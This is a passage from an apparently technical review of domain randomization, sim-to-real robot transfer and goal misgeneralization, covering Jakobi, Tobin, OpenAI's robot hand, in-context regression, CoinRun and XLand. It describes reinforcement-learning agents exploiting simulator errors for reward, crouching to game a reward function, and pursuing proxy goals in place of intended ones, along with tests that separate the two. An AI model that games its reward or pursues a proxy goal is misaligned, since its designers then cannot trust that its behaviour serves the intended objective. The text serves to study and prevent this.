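Muratore and colleagues give three causes of the gap between simulation and reality. Simulators leave out some physical effects, use inaccurate estimates of quantities such as mass, and advance time in small steps that only approximate continuous motion. Simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy may learn motor commands that are too weak to get the real robot moving.

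A constant error in the simulator is a misleading cue. If a simulated motor always responds slightly too fast, a policy that depends on the fast response earns full reward in every episode. Further training can make this worse, because it favours any movement that earns more reward, including those that only the error makes possible.

In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to copy a recorded jump, and it also worked on a real humanoid robot. After more training to jump higher, it failed on landing. Fey and colleagues say this is consistent with the policy exploiting errors in the simulated motors.

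### Jakobi's minimal simulations

In the 1990s, roboticists commonly thought that a simulation had to be as accurate as possible. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that it has to be right only about the features that the behaviour uses. His controllers were small neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which tests many candidates and makes altered copies of the best ones. His method has three steps:

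1. Choose a "base set", the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, and model them.
2. Identify everything else that the simulation contains only because the programmer had to put something there. Change each of these "implementation aspects" at random between trials, so much that the only workable strategy is to ignore it.
3. Vary the base set slightly between trials too, by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

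Each controller's score is its average over several trials. A controller that relies on an implementation aspect does well in some trials and badly in others, so it scores lower than a controller that doesn't rely on one.

The simulation has to vary between trials, not just within them. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and two colleagues added more noise to a simulation than the real robot experienced. The controllers evolved to use the noise and failed badly on the robot. Although the noise changed from moment to moment, it was present in every trial, so the controllers could rely on it, just as an agent can rely on the coin being at the end of a CoinRun level.

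Jakobi tested the method on a robot less than 6 cm across. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation used two separate corridors in place of the junction. When the robot reached the end of the first, the program moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze would have an opening. To stop controllers from relying on that wall, Jakobi made the sensor readings from it high in some trials, low in others, and random in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width from 13 to 23 cm, the robot's starting angle, and the amount by which its wheels drifted.

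Evolution in simulation took about four hours, compared with an estimated 17 months on a real robot. The controller that Jakobi tested turned the right way in all 60 real-world trials, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in training.

### Telling a triangle from a square

Jakobi's other task is closer to the problem of proxy goals. A robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square next to it, while lamps flashed on and off overhead. The simulation assumed only that the shapes were brighter than the wall. On a brightness scale from 0 to 15, wall pixels could have any value up to 13, and shape pixels were 14 or 15. The pattern of values within these ranges changed between trials. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could take any value, so they were useless to the robot.

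On the real robot, the evolved controller succeeded in 97 of 100 trials with the triangle on the left and 98 of 100 with it on the right. A controller that always went to the same side would have succeeded only about half the time, so these results are good evidence that the controller did not use location as a proxy. Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the real robot were about 80% reliable at best and failed completely under the flashing lights.

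It is less clear what the controller had learned about triangles. It used only three pixels of the camera image, so it would probably have approached other shapes that lit up those pixels in a similar pattern, but the tests included only a triangle and a square.

Jakobi acknowledges that the hardest part of the method is finding all the implementation aspects, some of which are subtle. Too much variation can also prevent any reliable controller from evolving. When he first tried the shape task with the kind of network from the earlier work, repeated runs failed, and he had to switch to another kind.

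### Random textures, lights and cameras

Tobin and colleagues applied the same principle to deep neural networks in 2017. Their detector had to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. They created each training image as follows:

1. Place the target and up to ten distractors at random positions on a simulated table.
2. Give the objects, table, floor, background and robot random textures. Each texture is a single colour, a blend of two colours, or a checked pattern.
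3. Choose the number of lights at random, along with their positions, directions and highlights.
4. Place the camera at random in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around its approximate real position, and change its angle and field of view slightly.
5. Render the image, add random noise, and label it with the target's true coordinates.

The simulated images looked nothing like photographs, but the detectors worked on real images. On 480 webcam images of eight geometric objects, they located the target to within 1.5 cm on average. Their error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the gap between simulation and reality remained. A robot then used two of the detectors to pick up objects from cluttered tables, succeeding in 38 of 40 attempts. Standard software planned the arm's movements.

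Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization to see which mattered. The table gives the average error in centimetres on real images.

| Training images | Target alone | Target with distractors | Target partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

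Removing the distractors had by far the largest effect, probably for the same reason as in the mazes. If every training image contains a single object, a detector that finds any object on the table does as well as one that finds the target. With distractors, the detector has to tell the target from other objects. Adding distractors is structural randomization because it changes what is in the scene, and random textures alone would not have had the same effect.

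Accuracy dropped significantly when the training images contained fewer than 1,000 different textures. With 1,000 textures, 10,000 images worked about as well as 1,000 images, which suggests that new textures were more useful than new object positions.

### Which visual choices matter

Alghonaim and Johns (2020) compared these choices more systematically in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*. Their networks had to estimate the position and orientation of simple objects in real photographs.

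One experiment tested eight levels of image quality, using 30,000 training images for each object at each level. The average sideways and vertical error in the image fell from 4.37 cm with the crudest images to 0.53 cm with the best. Most of this improvement came from adding directional lights, which reduced the error to 1.44 cm. Better shadows and smoother edges also helped. The best images took about three times as long to render as the crudest. When rendering time was limited, though, making just a quarter of the images high quality reduced the error sharply.

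This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of Tobin and colleagues with unrealistic images. In this experiment, the colours of the object and background were known in advance and there were no distractors, so lighting was one of the main things the simulator could get wrong. Shading also helps to reveal which way an object is facing, so in Jakobi's terms it may belong to the base set, which the simulator needs to model reasonably well.

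The other experiment used unfamiliar backgrounds and household objects such as cups and candles as distractors. Random textures and random distractors each improved accuracy, and combining them worked best. Distractors mattered more for estimating position. Random photographs as backgrounds were much less useful, and networks trained with them were among the worst.

Alghonaim and Johns varied the target's colour by only 10% around its real value, and their networks sometimes missed the target when another object had the same colour. Tobin and colleagues trained detectors with completely random target colours, and these could find targets close to objects of the same colour. This difference is what one would expect if Alghonaim and Johns's networks used the nearly fixed colour as a cue, though the two studies differ in many other ways. Whether relying on colour is a fault depends on the designer's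 purpose, since colour is useful information if the robot only ever has to find one blue cube.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Randomization can prepare a policy for the real world only if training includes conditions like those it will meet there. This is the support condition. If θ_real is the group of simulator settings that best matches the real robot and its surroundings, the training distribution Λ must give some probability to settings near it:

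$$\Lambda(\text{settings near }\theta_{\text{real}})>0$$

A simulator may also lack a physical effect altogether. No setting then matches reality, and widening the ranges may not help. To address this, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, use neural networks to disturb the forces at a simulated robot's joints in ways that depend on its state. These disturbances can imitate effects that a fixed list of parameters cannot, such as complicated motor behaviour.

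Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, show how both narrow and wide ranges can fail. They trained a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg to walk at commanded speeds, then tested it with a 15 kg load and on a slippery floor. The results below come from a second simulator, with a floor friction coefficient of 0.25.

| Training method | Range of added load | Range of friction | Success with 15 kg load | Success on slippery floor |
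|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | −1 to 3 kg | 0.4 to 1.2 | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization | −1 to 20 kg | 0.05 to 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Simulator settings fitted to test data | – | – | 96% | 0% |
| Learned simulator | – | – | 97% | 99% |

Both test conditions were outside the narrow ranges, and the robot collapsed under the load when using the policy trained on those ranges. The wide ranges included both conditions, but the policy trained on them made the robot walk on its knees. This kept the robot stable, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure because they wanted upright walking.

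The 0% success rate therefore reflects excessive caution, not falls. A low crouch is fairly safe with any load from zero to more than the robot's own weight. The reward function penalized a low posture and touching the ground with anything other than the feet, but these penalties were small, so crouching presumably still earned more reward on average. A policy trained on the same wide ranges, but able to infer the current conditions from its recent movements, succeeded 70% of the time with the load and 95% on the slippery floor.

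Fitting the simulator to data is also risky. The fitted settings worked well for the load, but the method estimated the slippery floor's friction as 0.89 instead of 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time.

### Measuring the robot before randomizing

*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, a 2025 review, describes a strategy that now dominates work on two-legged robots, in which engineers first make the simulator match the robot more closely and then randomize over narrower ranges, and this makes the policies less cautious.

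Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, take this furthest for the robot's own mechanics. They hold the robot's body in the air and swing its legs back and forth at increasing speed for 20 to 60 seconds. They then run 4,096 simulations in parallel and search for the settings that best reproduce the recorded movements. The search covers only four settings per joint (inertia, damping, friction and position offset) and one delay for the whole robot, typically about 49 settings in total.

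After this, Bjelonic and colleagues do not randomize the robot's mechanics at all. Their policies worked on three main robots and ten others. The four-legged robot ANYmal used 32% less energy to travel a given distance than with earlier methods, although some of this saving may come from a new reward function based on energy losses.

Some errors are too complicated to correct by adjusting a few settings. For a humanoid robot, Fey and colleagues trained a small network μ to correct the commands that the simulator receives. If f is the real robot's response to action a in state s, and f_sim is the simulator's, the network learns to minimize

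$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|f(s,a)-f_{\text{sim}}\big(s,\,a+\mu(o)\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

where o is a short record of recent joint movements. The training data came from 6.5 minutes of real walking. The researchers then trained new policies in the corrected simulator and compared them with policies trained in the original simulator with randomized robot properties. The new policies used 20% less torque when running. At a commanded speed of 3 metres per second, the comparison policy made the motors overheat within seconds, while the new one kept running.

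The correction also helped when the robot used its arms. The robot had to pull down with a specified force on an exercise band attached to a force meter, which required coordinating its whole body. The average force error of the policy trained in the corrected simulator was 43% lower than that of the comparison policy. This is some evidence that the approach extends beyond walking, though the task is very different from handling varied objects.

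Fey and colleagues had to remove a misleading cue from their method. To replay a recorded movement in the simulator, they needed to know how hard each foot was pressing on the ground. The simulator represents this force by letting the foot sink slightly into the floor, and an error of only 2 mm in the robot's height can halve it. They trained a network to estimate the foot's position from joint and motion sensors. If they had also given it the robot's height, it could have copied the height instead of learning how joints behave under load. This would have worked in simulation, but the real robot's height may not match the simulated height that produces the same force. They therefore left height out of the inputs, which is another way to make a cue unusable when the designer knows about it.

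Dai and colleagues replaced more of the simulator. They used about 30 minutes of real data to adapt a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, then trained the policy entirely on its predictions. In five real trials per condition, the adapted policy succeeded four times with the load and all five times on an oily floor, while the original policy failed every trial.

A policy can also exploit the peculiarities of a learned simulator. When Dai and colleagues trained their simulator on data from only one policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that immediately collapsed in the ordinary simulator. Collecting data with many policies reduced the problem, as did penalizing the policy for entering states where several versions of the prediction disagreed. Predicted episodes also had to be short, because errors build up. When the researchers lengthened them from 2 to 20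 seconds, success on slippery floors fell from 94% to 13%.

Randomization is still useful. Bjelonic and colleagues and Fey and colleagues all vary the terrain, the ground's friction and the pushes on the robot. An engineer can measure a robot's motors in advance but not every floor it will walk on. Fey and colleagues also used randomization to train the walking policy that collected their data. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), two humanoid robots learned to walk in simulation with randomized mass, friction, motor control and delays. In the hardest version, the simulator pushed them every one to three seconds.

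### What robots reveal about goals

Most of these studies measure whether a skill works outside the simulator. When a robot falls under a heavy load or fails on landing, that is a capability failure, and we learn little from it about what the robot was pursuing. Success is also hard to interpret, because the walking and jumping tests did not make the robot choose between the intended goal and something that had accompanied that goal in training.

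Walking policies may have less opportunity to learn a proxy goal. They receive the desired speed and direction as an input, which changes often during training, for example every 10 seconds in the 15-minute experiments. A policy that always walked forward would lose reward whenever the command was to go backwards or turn. Changing the command randomizes the goal itself, which probably does more to prevent such a proxy than varying the robot's mass or the floor's friction.

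Robots that have to find their goal in a scene are more like the mouse in the maze. Suppose a robot learns to carry cups to a sink that is always under a window. If its designers randomized the weight of the cups, the texture of the walls and the strength of the motors, the robot might work perfectly in real kitchens with the same arrangement. But it could still have learned to take cups to the window instead of the sink. To find out, the designers would need to test it in a kitchen where the sink is away from the window.

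## Agents that infer which environment they are in

The two-legged robot that had walked on its knees did much better with a policy that could infer the current conditions from its recent movements. Memory lets an agent work out which kind of environment it is in and adapt. But its initial expectations come from its training distribution. If the coin was nearly always at the end of the level in training, a well-trained agent should expect to find it there.

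### Why hidden factors reward memory

Suppose a robot has to push a puck ten times on a table that is equally likely to be slippery or rough and looks the same either way. A gentle push earns 1 on the slippery table and nothing on the rough one, and a hard push does the reverse. A medium push earns 0.6 on both.

Without memory, the robot does best by using medium pushes throughout, which earns 6. With memory, it can make one medium push, see how far the puck slides, and use the right push for the remaining nine, which earns 9.6. If the table were always slippery, the robot would earn 10 with or without memory.

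Memory therefore helps only if the hidden factor affects what the agent should do, which a random wall colour does not. The factor also has to stay the same for a while. If the friction changed before every push, the first push would give the robot no information about the friction in the second. Muratore and colleagues say that roboticists most often draw the factors once per episode, without a rigorous justification. They also suggest interpreting the distribution over simulators as uncertainty about the real world.

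### A limit on the loss in the real world

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) use this reading to calculate how much a randomized policy can lose. They treat the simulator as a set of M decision processes that share states, actions and rewards but differ in what tends to follow each action. One of them, θ_real, matches the real world, but the designer doesn't know which. Each training episode uses one process chosen at random, and the agent isn't told which.

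The gap is the difference between the best possible return in the real world and the return of the policy π that comes out of training:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta_{\text{real}})-V(\pi;\theta_{\text{real}})$$

In a single known process, the best action depends only on the current state. When the process is unknown, the best action generally depends on the whole history, because past states and actions are evidence about which process the agent is in.

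Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best history-dependent policy on average over the M processes. They can't say exactly what this policy does, so they compare it with a simpler one that they can analyse:

1. Construct a policy that first experiments to find out which process it is in and then acts optimally for that process. Suppose it loses at most C in every process.
2. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most C.
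3. No loss can be negative. The trained policy's losses in all M processes therefore add up to at most MC, and its loss in the real world can't exceed MC.

If the processes all differ clearly somewhere, the agent can identify the real one quickly. The gap then grows only with a power of the logarithm of H, the number of steps. If some processes are nearly identical, the gap is at most of the order of

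$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

where D is a limit on how long the agent needs, on average, to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, running the robot for four times as long halves the loss per step. No policy can improve on the square root of H in the worst case. A policy without memory can do much worse. In the puck example it loses 0.4 on every push, however many pushes it makes, while the robot with memory loses 0.4 once.

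The theory's assumptions are demanding. The real world has to be in the set, or at least close to processes that training samples reasonably often. The agent also has to be able to recover from its mistakes, which the limit D expresses. Chen and colleagues show that without this recovery assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to H. CoinRun violates the assumption because a character that falls into lava can't go back and try something else.

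The guarantee is also weaker for rare environments, as it was for rare distinguishing levels. If the real world resembles a fraction p of training, the limit on the loss becomes C/p, even if the agent has a perfect memory. When p is 2%, the limit is 50 times C.

### Pushing a puck with a real arm

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested how much memory helps on a real version of the puck problem, in which a robot arm had to push a puck to a random target on a table. In simulation, they randomized 95 physical parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its normal value) and the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5). They made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm.

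The policy with memory used an LSTM, a network that updates an internal state at every step. The other policies had no internal state, but one of them also received the last eight states and actions as input, which covered about a third of a second.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Short history, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
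| No memory, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization made the largest difference. Memory seems to have helped further, but with so few trials, it is uncertain by how much. The LSTM policy also succeeded 91% of the time when Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

They then removed one kind of randomization at a time. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions, and 25% without sensor noise. The sensor noise changed at every step, so it gave the agent no lasting property to identify. Some of the LSTM's advantage may therefore have come from smoothing noisy readings rather than from working out the physics.

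### A robot hand with and without memory

OpenAI used the same approach for a harder task, turning a block to a series of target orientations in a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained policies in simulation and counted how many targets in a row, up to 50, the real hand reached before dropping the block or getting stuck.

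The simulated results match the puck example. Policies with and without memory learned equally fast and ended up equally good when the environment was not randomized, but the policy with memory did better when it was. Randomization also slowed learning, so that reaching a level that took 3 years of simulated experience without it took about 100 years with it.

On the real hand, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets, compared with 3.5 for a policy without it. The comparison is weakened because the trials took place at different times, and the hand often broke and changed slightly with each repair. When OpenAI reran the better policy for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, after changing the hardware and the simulator, its median fell from 13 to 2, so changes to the set-up can evidently affect performance as much as memory did.

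The network's internal state provides more direct evidence. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, Andrychowicz and colleagues could predict from that state, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The network had not been explicitly trained to record the block's size.

### Automatic domain randomization step by step

For the Rubik's cube, OpenAI stopped choosing the ranges by hand. Its researchers thought that if the training environments were varied enough, a network of limited size could not memorize a separate solution for each one and would have to learn how to adapt. Automatic domain randomization widens the ranges as the policy improves:

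1. Start with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot, so that the lower and upper ends of each factor's range are the same.
2. In some episodes, pick one factor and set it to the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw the other factors at random from theirs, and record how many targets the policy reaches.
3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards. Then clear the results.
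4. In the remaining episodes, draw every factor at random. The policy trains on both kinds of episode.

The table shows the average number of block targets reached, again out of 50, with ten trials of each policy on the real hand.

| Randomization | Training time | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
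| Automatic, later | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, later still | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest run | Longer, with more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The ranges widened throughout, but the policies also had more training, so the improvement down the table doesn't show the effect of width alone. The fair comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges reached five times as many targets on the real hand.

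In two of ten trials, the best policy made all 43 moves needed to fully scramble the Rubik's cube, which is as hard as solving it. It got at least halfway in six. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned.

### Testing whether the hand adapts

A policy could succeed on the real hand by moving in a way that suits every cube, without learning anything about the particular one it is holding. To find out, OpenAI ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped a cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds each. Part of that delay came from the cube's awkward starting position, so the researchers also interfered after the 10th and 30th flips:

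- **Erasing the memory.** The next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. The cube and the hand hadn't changed, so the policy must have been using information that it had gathered earlier in the trial.
- **Changing the physics.** Flips slowed down again, and the policy failed more often than after a memory reset. It was probably still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.
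- **Disabling a joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined. The policy never quite caught up with one that had started the trial with a disabled joint, perhaps because it had settled on some conclusions about the hand too early.

The disabled joint suggests that adaptation can be incomplete when an environment changes after the agent has got used to it.

The policy's internal state reflected some factors better than others. From it, the researchers could tell with more than 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger than average, but accuracy for mass was only 50–60%, close to guessing. They suspect that mass matters less for turning the faces. In the block task, accuracy for size rose from 68% to 83% when policies were trained with wider randomization ranges, though these policies had also trained for longer.

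Like the walking robots, the arm and the hand received their targets as inputs, so they learned to infer the physics but not the goal. An agent could use memory in the same way to infer the location of a reward or even the rules of a task, as the adaptive agent trained in the XLand task space does.

### When a network stops relying on its training tasks

An agent that adapts could be inferring which of its training environments it is in, or it could be using a more general method that also works in other environments. Experiments with transformers, the networks behind language models, make this distinction precise. Transformers are capable of in-context learning, which means they can learn a task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights.

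*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies linear regression, which is simple enough that the best possible predictions can be calculated. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network receives up to 16 examples, each with an input x and an output y = w·x plus noise, and predicts the output for each new input. Training used a fixed set of M tasks, with each w drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, and new examples every time.

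A predictor that has memorized the training tasks weights each one by how well it fits the examples so far:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This predictor is the best possible one on the training tasks, but it can't represent a task that is far from all of them. The alternative is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for every possible w and treats values near zero as more likely. It is the best predictor for new tasks from the Gaussian distribution.

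With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks made it more like the memorizing predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above that threshold, even though memorizing would have given a lower training error.

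Each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of w, from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold only about doubled, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold. Making a small transformer larger raised it, perhaps because a larger network can memorize more tasks. Below the threshold, small transformers typically became more like ridge regression early in training and then less like it, so a designer who tested one early could overestimate how well it would eventually generalize.

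*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift consistently across several kinds of task, including drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) suggests that memorizing and generalizing are separate processes, because one change to training sped up memorization without affecting generalization, and another delayed generalization without affecting memorization. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), increasing the number of tasks from 24 to 192, with the same total amount of data, narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks, but a simpler type of learner also became less accurate on the familiar ones.

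Generalization depends on how much of the task space the training tasks cover, as well as on how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) places the tasks on a sphere and trains transformers on the part around one pole. The transformers learned to solve tasks near the opposite pole only when the training region extended about 120° from its centre. On a globe, a region that size centred on the North Pole would reach about 30° south. The angle stayed about the same when the tasks had more dimensions.

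This is somewhat encouraging for randomization, because the transformers solved kinds of task that were left out of training. But Raventós and colleagues used every training task equally often and drew all of them from the same distribution as the test tasks. Their result shows that a network can stop relying on a particular list of tasks, but not that it would give up an expectation that was correct in 98% of training.

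### Ten places for a coin

Consider an agent that wants the coin and reasons perfectly from its training. A level has ten places where the coin could be, one of which is the right-hand end. In 98% of training levels the coin is at the end, and in the other 2% it is equally likely to be in any of the ten places. Before the agent looks anywhere, the probability that the coin is at the end is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1, or 98.2%. If it then finds j of the other places empty, the probability becomes

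$$P(\text{end}\mid j\text{ places empty})=\frac{0.982}{1-0.002\,j}$$

| Other places found empty | Chance that the coin is at the end, as in training | Chance that the coin is at the end, if coins are anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 20% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

Each empty place makes the agent more confident that the coin is at the end, partly because it makes a random level less likely. After five empty places, the chance that the agent is in a random level has dropped from 2% to about 1%. Heading right is the correct decision throughout. In levels where the coin is equally likely to be anywhere, the same agent would succeed 10% of the time if it had time to visit only one place. It would behave much like an agent whose goal is to reach the end, even though it has the intended goal.

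An agent that plays several levels in a row could use memory to correct its expectation, depending on how the designer randomizes the levels. If each level independently has a 2% chance of being random, the last coin's position gives no information about the next. Even after ten levels in a row with the coin away from the end, an agent that assumes the levels still follow the training distribution should expect the next coin at the end with probability 98.2%.

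If the designer instead randomizes whole runs of levels, so that coins are anywhere throughout 2% of runs and always at the end in the rest, the share of random levels is still 2%. But a single coin away from the end now proves that the agent is in a randomized run, and its estimate of the chance that the next coin is at the end drops from 98.2% to 10%. This calculation assumes an ideal learner. The agent that Shah and colleagues trained to visit spheres could observe its own penalties but still kept following a partner that led it the wrong way.

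### Hidden coins and visible coins

An agent that can't see a coin might head right because it expects the coin to be at the end of the level. That expectation doesn't explain why an agent would run past a coin in plain view, since it no longer has to guess where the coin is. When the coin is hidden, an agent pursuing the coin and one pursuing the end of the level both go right, so these levels can't be used to tell them apart.

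One way to distinguish an agent whose goal is the coin from one whose goal is the end of the level is to place a visible coin a short, safe detour off the route to the end. Only the first agent takes the detour. A second test is to let the agent see that there is no coin at the end. An agent whose goal is the coin should then search elsewhere. Both tests are informative only if the agent can recognize a coin and make the necessary jumps.

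The original CoinRun agents ran past visible coins, so a reasonable expectation that the coin would be at the end doesn't fully explain their behavior. But nothing in their training showed whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels provides that information. A perfect reasoner trained on those levels would still look for a hidden coin at the end first, but would pick up any coin it could see and safely reach.

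## XLand and generated worlds

A CoinRun agent has to work out from its rewards whether to pursue the coin or the end of the level. A designer can instead describe the goal to the agent and change the description from level to level. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues did this on a very large scale in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), using XLand, a space of 3D games that DeepMind built for training agents. More recently, DeepMind has tested agents in worlds that a neural network generates from a text prompt.

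### How XLand builds a task

Each XLand task combines a world, a game and the other players.

- **World:** A program lays out floors, walls and ramps on a grid, then places the players and objects. The test worlds have 12 movable objects: a cube, a sphere, a pyramid and a slab, each in black, purple and yellow. Training worlds come from a similar process. A 9 × 9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.
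- **Game:** Each player has a goal, which may conflict with the goals of the others.
- **Other players:** One or two co-players follow policies that do nothing, act at random, or come from earlier rounds of training.

Goals consist of predicates, which are simple statements about the world that are either true or false. They say that one thing is near, on, holding or seeing another. Joining predicates with "and" gives an option, and joining options with "or" gives a goal, such as

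$$\big[\text{hold(me, purple sphere)}\wedge\text{near(me, yellow cube)}\big]\;\vee\;\text{on(black pyramid, red floor)}$$

The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step in which its goal is true. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. With about 200 predicates, and up to three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals.

The agent receives its own goal, a first-person image and a signal from any object it is holding. It doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it has to judge from what it sees whether the goal is true. The network apparently learned to do this, because Stooke and colleagues could tell from its internal state, with at least 80% accuracy, whether the agent was currently earning reward.

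### Which tasks the agent trains on

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. Before using a task, the training program runs the agent and a randomly acting policy on it ten times each. It accepts the task if the agent rarely scores very highly but usually beats the random policy, and if the random policy does badly. For example, the program might require the agent to beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten attempts. The thresholds changed during training, as those of better-performing agents were copied to others. Without this filter, performance fell by about 65%.

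This filter could preserve a proxy goal by rejecting the tasks that would correct it, as could the success rate that Tiboni and colleagues required. If the agent succeeds by accident in half its attempts at such tasks, it will succeed in all ten attempts on only about one task in 1,000.

### Results on new games

The researchers trained five generations of agents, each of which started by imitating the best agent from the previous generation. They tested the agents on 1,678 new combinations of world and game, each with seven different co-player policies. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of these tasks, and the researchers concluded that the rest were impossible even for people. This is a lenient measure, since a single rewarded step out of 900 was enough to count.

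The other scores are more informative. Stooke and colleagues compared the agent with the best mixture of previously trained agents. Its median score was 112% of the mixture's, and it scored at least 82% of the mixture's score in nine tasks out of ten. On 42 tasks they wrote by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, the agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, which is at least 65% of the best achievable score.

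The agents also failed some hand-written tasks in which a chasm separated them from an object they had to reach. They fell in and could not get out. The training generator never produced inescapable places, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to assume they could not get trapped. If so, they failed because of a mistaken expectation rather than a wrong goal.

In another task, the agent had to lead a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player was following the agent, so the agent only needed to walk there, but it never did. After 30 minutes of further training on the task, it succeeded consistently. The average score alone would not have distinguished these two failures from each other or from the pursuit of a proxy goal.

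### When the goal is an input

In XLand, unlike in the maze with cheese in the corner, no single fixed goal earns reward in every task. An agent that always fetches the purple cube earns nothing when its goal is to hold the yellow sphere, so an agent has to use the description of its goal to do well across tasks.

It can still misread the description. Suppose purple pyramids were always on the top floor during training. An agent that responded to "near the purple pyramid" by going to the top floor would earn full reward, and it might respond correctly to every other description. The distinguishing share therefore has to be measured separately for each description g:

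$$\alpha_g=P(\text{the intended and proxy readings conflict}\mid g)$$

If g appears in a fraction f of training tasks, and the misreading loses a fraction L of the possible return when the readings conflict, the average loss over all of training is

$$f\,\alpha_g\,L$$

With f at 0.1%, α_g at 10% and L at 0.9, the loss is 0.009%. A large variety of goals can thus make the loss from any one misreading very small. But goals share parts, which helps. An agent that misreads "purple pyramid" will make the same mistake in every goal that mentions one, so f should count all of those goals together.

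XLand's design protects against some misreadings. The generator produces worlds and games separately, so a description can occur with many layouts. The 12 objects also act as distractors for one another. An agent that responds to "yellow sphere" by picking a yellow object at random will be right a quarter of the time, and one that picks a sphere at random will be right a third of the time. By contrast, the maze agent that learned to seek yellow had only ever seen one object at a time. However, the filter selects particular combinations of world and game, which could bring back some of the correlations that separate generation removes.

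Stooke and colleagues tested whether the agent would follow a change of goal. In 500 simple tasks, they gave it one goal for the first third of a longer episode, then replaced it with another. Its score on the new goal was almost the same whether or not they erased its memory at the switch, even though its goal had never changed mid-episode in training. This is good evidence that the agent used the current goal description instead of persisting with the earlier goal.

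An agent that misread "purple pyramid" as "top floor" would pass the same test, because it would go to the top floor whenever the description mentioned the pyramid. To detect the misreading, a test would have to keep the description the same and move the pyramid instead.

Agents can also learn tendencies that are not in any description. In one test, the agent could use either of two equally convenient spheres, but another player wanted one of them. As training went on, agents increasingly chose the sphere the other player didn't want, even though this did not necessarily raise their average return in that game. They had presumably learned to avoid conflict in games where doing so raised their return.

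### AdA and the size of the task pool

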